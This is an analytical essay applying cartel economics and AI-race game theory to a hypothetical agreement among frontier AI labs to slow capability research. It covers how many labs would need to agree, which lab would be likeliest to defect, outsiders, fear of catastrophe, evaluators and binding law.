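The frontier AI labs have not agreed to limit how fast they develop models, so the agreement assessed here is hypothetical. Each lab would promise to spend less of its computing power on making its models more capable. A lab that broke the promise could pull ahead of its rivals.

### How many labs would have to agree

Leaders of four labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI) spoke in favour of pacing in September. The White House accord has six signatories, five of which are labs. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips to the others, and a slowdown could reduce its sales.

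A third count would include Chinese developers. In September the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis test results reprinted in the newsletter The Code. Adding the Chinese companies that make these models brings the count to nine.

| Count | Labs | Bertrand δ* | Cournot δ* | δ* if each partner has an even chance of cooperating |
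|---|---|---|---|---|
| September's endorsers | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Labs in the accord | 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| With four Chinese developers | 9 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.996 |

These figures come from the earlier formulas for equal firms. The Bertrand threshold fits better if customers quickly switch to the most capable model, and the Cournot threshold fits better if they keep using several models.

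In market experiments, groups of four or more rarely colluded without communicating but often did when they could talk. Four or five AI labs could therefore plausibly sustain an agreement if they could negotiate openly, but antitrust law makes that risky. Nine labs would find it harder even with open negotiation.

The number of labs to count depends on how long the restraint is meant to last. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The count can therefore leave out Chinese labs for a six-week delay, but it has to include them for a two-year delay.

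### Whether the leader or a follower would break ranks

The top labs' models are close in capability. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with a score of 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Meta's best model scored 48. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

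Further down, American and Chinese labs overlap. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored 149 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 150. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 158. An agreement among American labs could thus include a lab no more capable than a Chinese lab it left out.

Computing power is the labs' equivalent of capacity, and they can redirect it quickly because the same chips serve customers and do research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab at full speed spends half of its computing power on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety. Such a lab could nearly double its research without buying a chip if it stopped serving customers. All the labs can therefore cheat and retaliate, and the lab with the most computing power can do so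 on the largest scale.

Revenue affects how long a lab can afford to hold back. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales and investors.

In the capacity model described earlier, the largest firm is often the most tempted to cheat because its rivals can do little to punish it. A leading AI lab is also hard to punish, since rivals that resume racing start from behind, but it has less to gain from cheating while its lead is secure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and argues that the frontrunner may pause while it is ahead, whereas the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

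*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers limited support for monitoring the lab that is behind. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. Each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied.

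Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The evidence for the effect of being behind is weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis done after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, and the effect was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis but not in another. In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm every lab.

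On balance, a close follower with ample computing power seems most likely to break the agreement, especially if the agreement fixes the labs' ranking, as quotas did for firms in the German cement cartel that Readymix broke. Anthropic, which topped the index in November, has pushed hard for pacing. That fits the idea that a leader loses little by waiting, but a rule holding every lab to the same speed would also protect Anthropic's lead.

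Followers might prefer terms like those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms can sustain restraint by letting the one that is behind race until it draws level, while the leader waits. The Quebec petrol cartel made a similar concession when it let low-cost chains raise their prices last. A leading lab would concede much more, because it would give up its lead rather than an afternoon's sales.

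### Outsiders and new entrants

The developers of open-weight models are the most obvious competitive fringe, and they can catch up quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in June that the best open-weight models scored 44 on its index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In July it reported that Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. The gap depends partly on the test, since the same two models were six points apart on a revised index in September.

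Export controls on advanced chips limit how far Chinese firms outside the agreement can expand. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it tries to coordinate with China on safety. The controls resemble a cartel's attempt to deny outsiders something they need, although the government imposes them and has its own reasons.

New firms can enter the industry more easily than they can reach the frontier. In November Thinking Machines, a young American company, released an open-weight model that scored 20, less than half of what the leaders had scored two months earlier. The model is small and built for efficiency, so its score may understate what the company can do.

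A serious challenger needs a very large supply of chips and electricity, and people who know how to use them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one Apple researcher with a pay package of more than $200 million.

These barriers would protect a short agreement better than a long one. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does with it. If outsiders' computing power grew at the same rate, they would have 16 times as much after two years and could use it to catch up with frontier labs that had hardly advanced.

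### Where the cartel analogy fails

A price cartel benefits its members at their buyers' expense, whereas restraint on AI might protect buyers, outsiders and the labs themselves. One reason, given in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

Customers might still lose from a slowdown, which in Gan's model frees computing power to serve them but delays better models. The labs also have a commercial reason to slow down together, because one of them will win the market at any speed and racing mostly changes which one. An agreement could therefore both reduce danger and increase the labs' profits, so an assessor can't infer their motive from the fact that they would benefit.

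A lab outside a restraint agreement could cause the disaster that the members slowed down to avoid, whereas a firm outside a price cartel only takes some of the cartel's sales. Each member of a restraint agreement therefore has less reason to hold back, since doing so may achieve nothing.

Cheating is also harder to see than among petrol stations, which show their prices on signs, because labs train models inside their own data centres. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway, which few people outside the company could have checked. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

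The most serious difference is that rivals' punishment may come too late. A firm that undercuts a price cartel usually loses its advantage once the others cut their prices, but a lab that secretly builds a better model might use it to build the next one and stay ahead. No lab has yet kept such a lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index longer than any other model, and rivals eventually passed it. But Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, so past leads may be a poor guide to future ones.

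### An illustration with a permanent lead

A small change to the price-setting model shows how much a permanent lead matters. The figures are invented and do not estimate any lab's prospects.

As before, each of n equal labs earns 100/n per period by keeping to the agreement, or almost 100 once by deviating. With probability h, a lab that deviates then has a lead that nobody can undo and keeps earning 100 for ever. Otherwise the others catch up, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. The lab keeps to the agreement if

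(100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + hδ × 100 / (1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) / 100 and rearranging gives

δ(1 − h) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Chance of a permanent lead (h) | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs | 5 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.94 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | none | none |

At an h of 0.2, two labs need a discount factor of 0.63 and four need 0.94, but five can't sustain the agreement however patient they are. Once h reaches 1/n, more patience doesn't help. In a group of five, a very patient lab can keep a certain fifth of the profit or cheat for a one-in-five chance of all of it, which is worth the same on average, and cheating also brings in whatever the lab earns while doing it. An h of 0.2 would therefore rule out an agreement among the five labs in the accord if it relied only on the threat of renewed competition.

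### How a shared fear of disaster changes the sum

Several lab leaders say they take the danger seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It also quotes Altman and Musk describing advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

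If a deviation starts a race with a 50% chance of a disaster that ends all later profits, a permanent lead is worth half as much. With h at 0.2, the threshold for four labs then falls from 0.94 to 0.83, and five labs can sustain the agreement at 0.89.

This works only if restraint would prevent the disaster. If the labs expect a 50% chance of disaster whatever they do, perhaps because of labs outside the agreement, they expect less future benefit from keeping it. The threshold for four labs then rises to 0.97. Fear of disaster can therefore help sustain an agreement if it includes every dangerous lab, but can weaken it if some are left out.

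Tan is more pessimistic in *The Suicide Region*, which argues that if the United States and China race to deploy advanced AI first, a disaster would hit both whichever of them caused it. The prospect of that loss therefore gives neither country a reason to let the other go first, and both may race even when they expect to lose by it. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), acknowledges that it assumes two identical players, though the real race may include companies and smaller states.

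Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because the firms in their model can respond to each other by changing speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, the model gives these results:

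- Below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain lasting restraint.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may restrain themselves or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, they can restrain themselves, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

Fear can sustain restraint between profit-seeking firms only if it is strong enough. At intermediate levels of fear, the firms can also remain stuck in a race both would prefer to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so leaders who also cared about everyone else would find restraint easier.

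### What models of AI races say about numbers and inequality

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects danger when there is no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much the teams mind losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

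If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when s = μ / (en). If μ / (en) exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 80% with five.

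Adding teams can make the race less dangerous when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. When capability matters much more than cutting corners, this can outweigh the danger from extra competition. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

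When all capabilities are public, the race is safer if the winner has a large lead over the team in second place. Extra teams are dangerous partly because they tend to shrink that lead. Similar firms usually find it easier to form a cartel, but similarity may make the race more dangerous among labs that have no agreement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for each of them, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway.

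In the model, extra resources for each firm always speed up development, but their effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make the race safer, so limits on computing power could make it more dangerous.

Gan's model quantifies a similar argument. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, three equal labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions rather than results.

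A lab in this model will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The number of labs enters the first term because each lab bears only its own share of the danger it creates. It enters the second because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from. With three labs, the formula gives about 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month, but the labs acting together would accept a month's delay for 0.25.

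| Labs and rule | Computing power spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |
| 3 labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 3 labs under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The table assumes that adding a lab does not by itself add danger if all the labs do the same share of research. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, each can end up doing less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. If the chance of catastrophe in the baseline race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4%. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. The model also has equal labs and no foreign rivals.

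If one of the three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar effect in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when a lab can credibly commit to caution.

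Simulations with AI players add little so far. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play races of two to five companies, based on the game that Fernández Domingos and Han used. The effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race, so even a plausible sequence of choices may not reflect a strategy.

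### What evaluators and binding law would change

Embedded evaluators could help rivals detect cheating sooner. Fudenberg and Koh study firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy a model. In the example above, with a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, their formulas imply that restraint holds only if rivals detect cheating before the cheater has a lead that raises its profit by about 30%. At a high enough hazard, detection time no longer matters because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

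In the illustration with a permanent lead, faster detection would lower h. If evaluators reduced it from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold for four labs would fall from 0.94 to 0.79, and five labs could sustain the agreement with a threshold of 0.84. The evaluators would have to report changes in speed as well as safety failures, and their reports would have to reach the other labs in time.

Labs that have agreed to hold back can use information about their rivals to detect and punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose once and have no agreement, so they can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Sharing details of progress could therefore do more harm than good when labs have no agreement.

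Audits that don't limit the speed of development would help less. Gan calculates that if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited research. By this reasoning, the White House accord could make models safer without slowing the race.

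A binding law could impose penalties that don't depend on rivals' willingness to retaliate, and it would remove most of the antitrust risk. But a fine that only removes the immediate gain from cheating may not be enough. In the illustration, with h at 0.2, such a fine would deter four labs from cheating at any discount factor, because a guaranteed quarter of the profit is worth more than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Six labs would still cheat, because a guaranteed sixth is worth less than that chance. To deter them, the law would have to take away the lead itself, for example by stopping the cheating lab from training or using the new model.

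Amodei proposes giving the government that kind of power over models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models a lab uses only internally. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring these risks is still immature.

### Whether an agreement among American labs is enough

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Without it, outsiders would catch up before the members had finished what they slowed down to do.

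Amodei puts more weight on American law and on each lab's choices. He believes developers can make the risks very small if they choose well. Mowshowitz is critical of Anthropic but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

Judging by Gan's figures, both views could be partly right. In the model, a common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months, the longest lead Amodei usually sees over Chinese models, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Without that limit, the labs would choose a much longer delay, and the chance would fall to 6%. A domestic agreement could remove a substantial part of the risk, but removing most of the rest would require labs outside the United States to cooperate. The comparison favors the domestic agreement because the model leaves out any danger from Chinese labs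 that keep racing during the delay.
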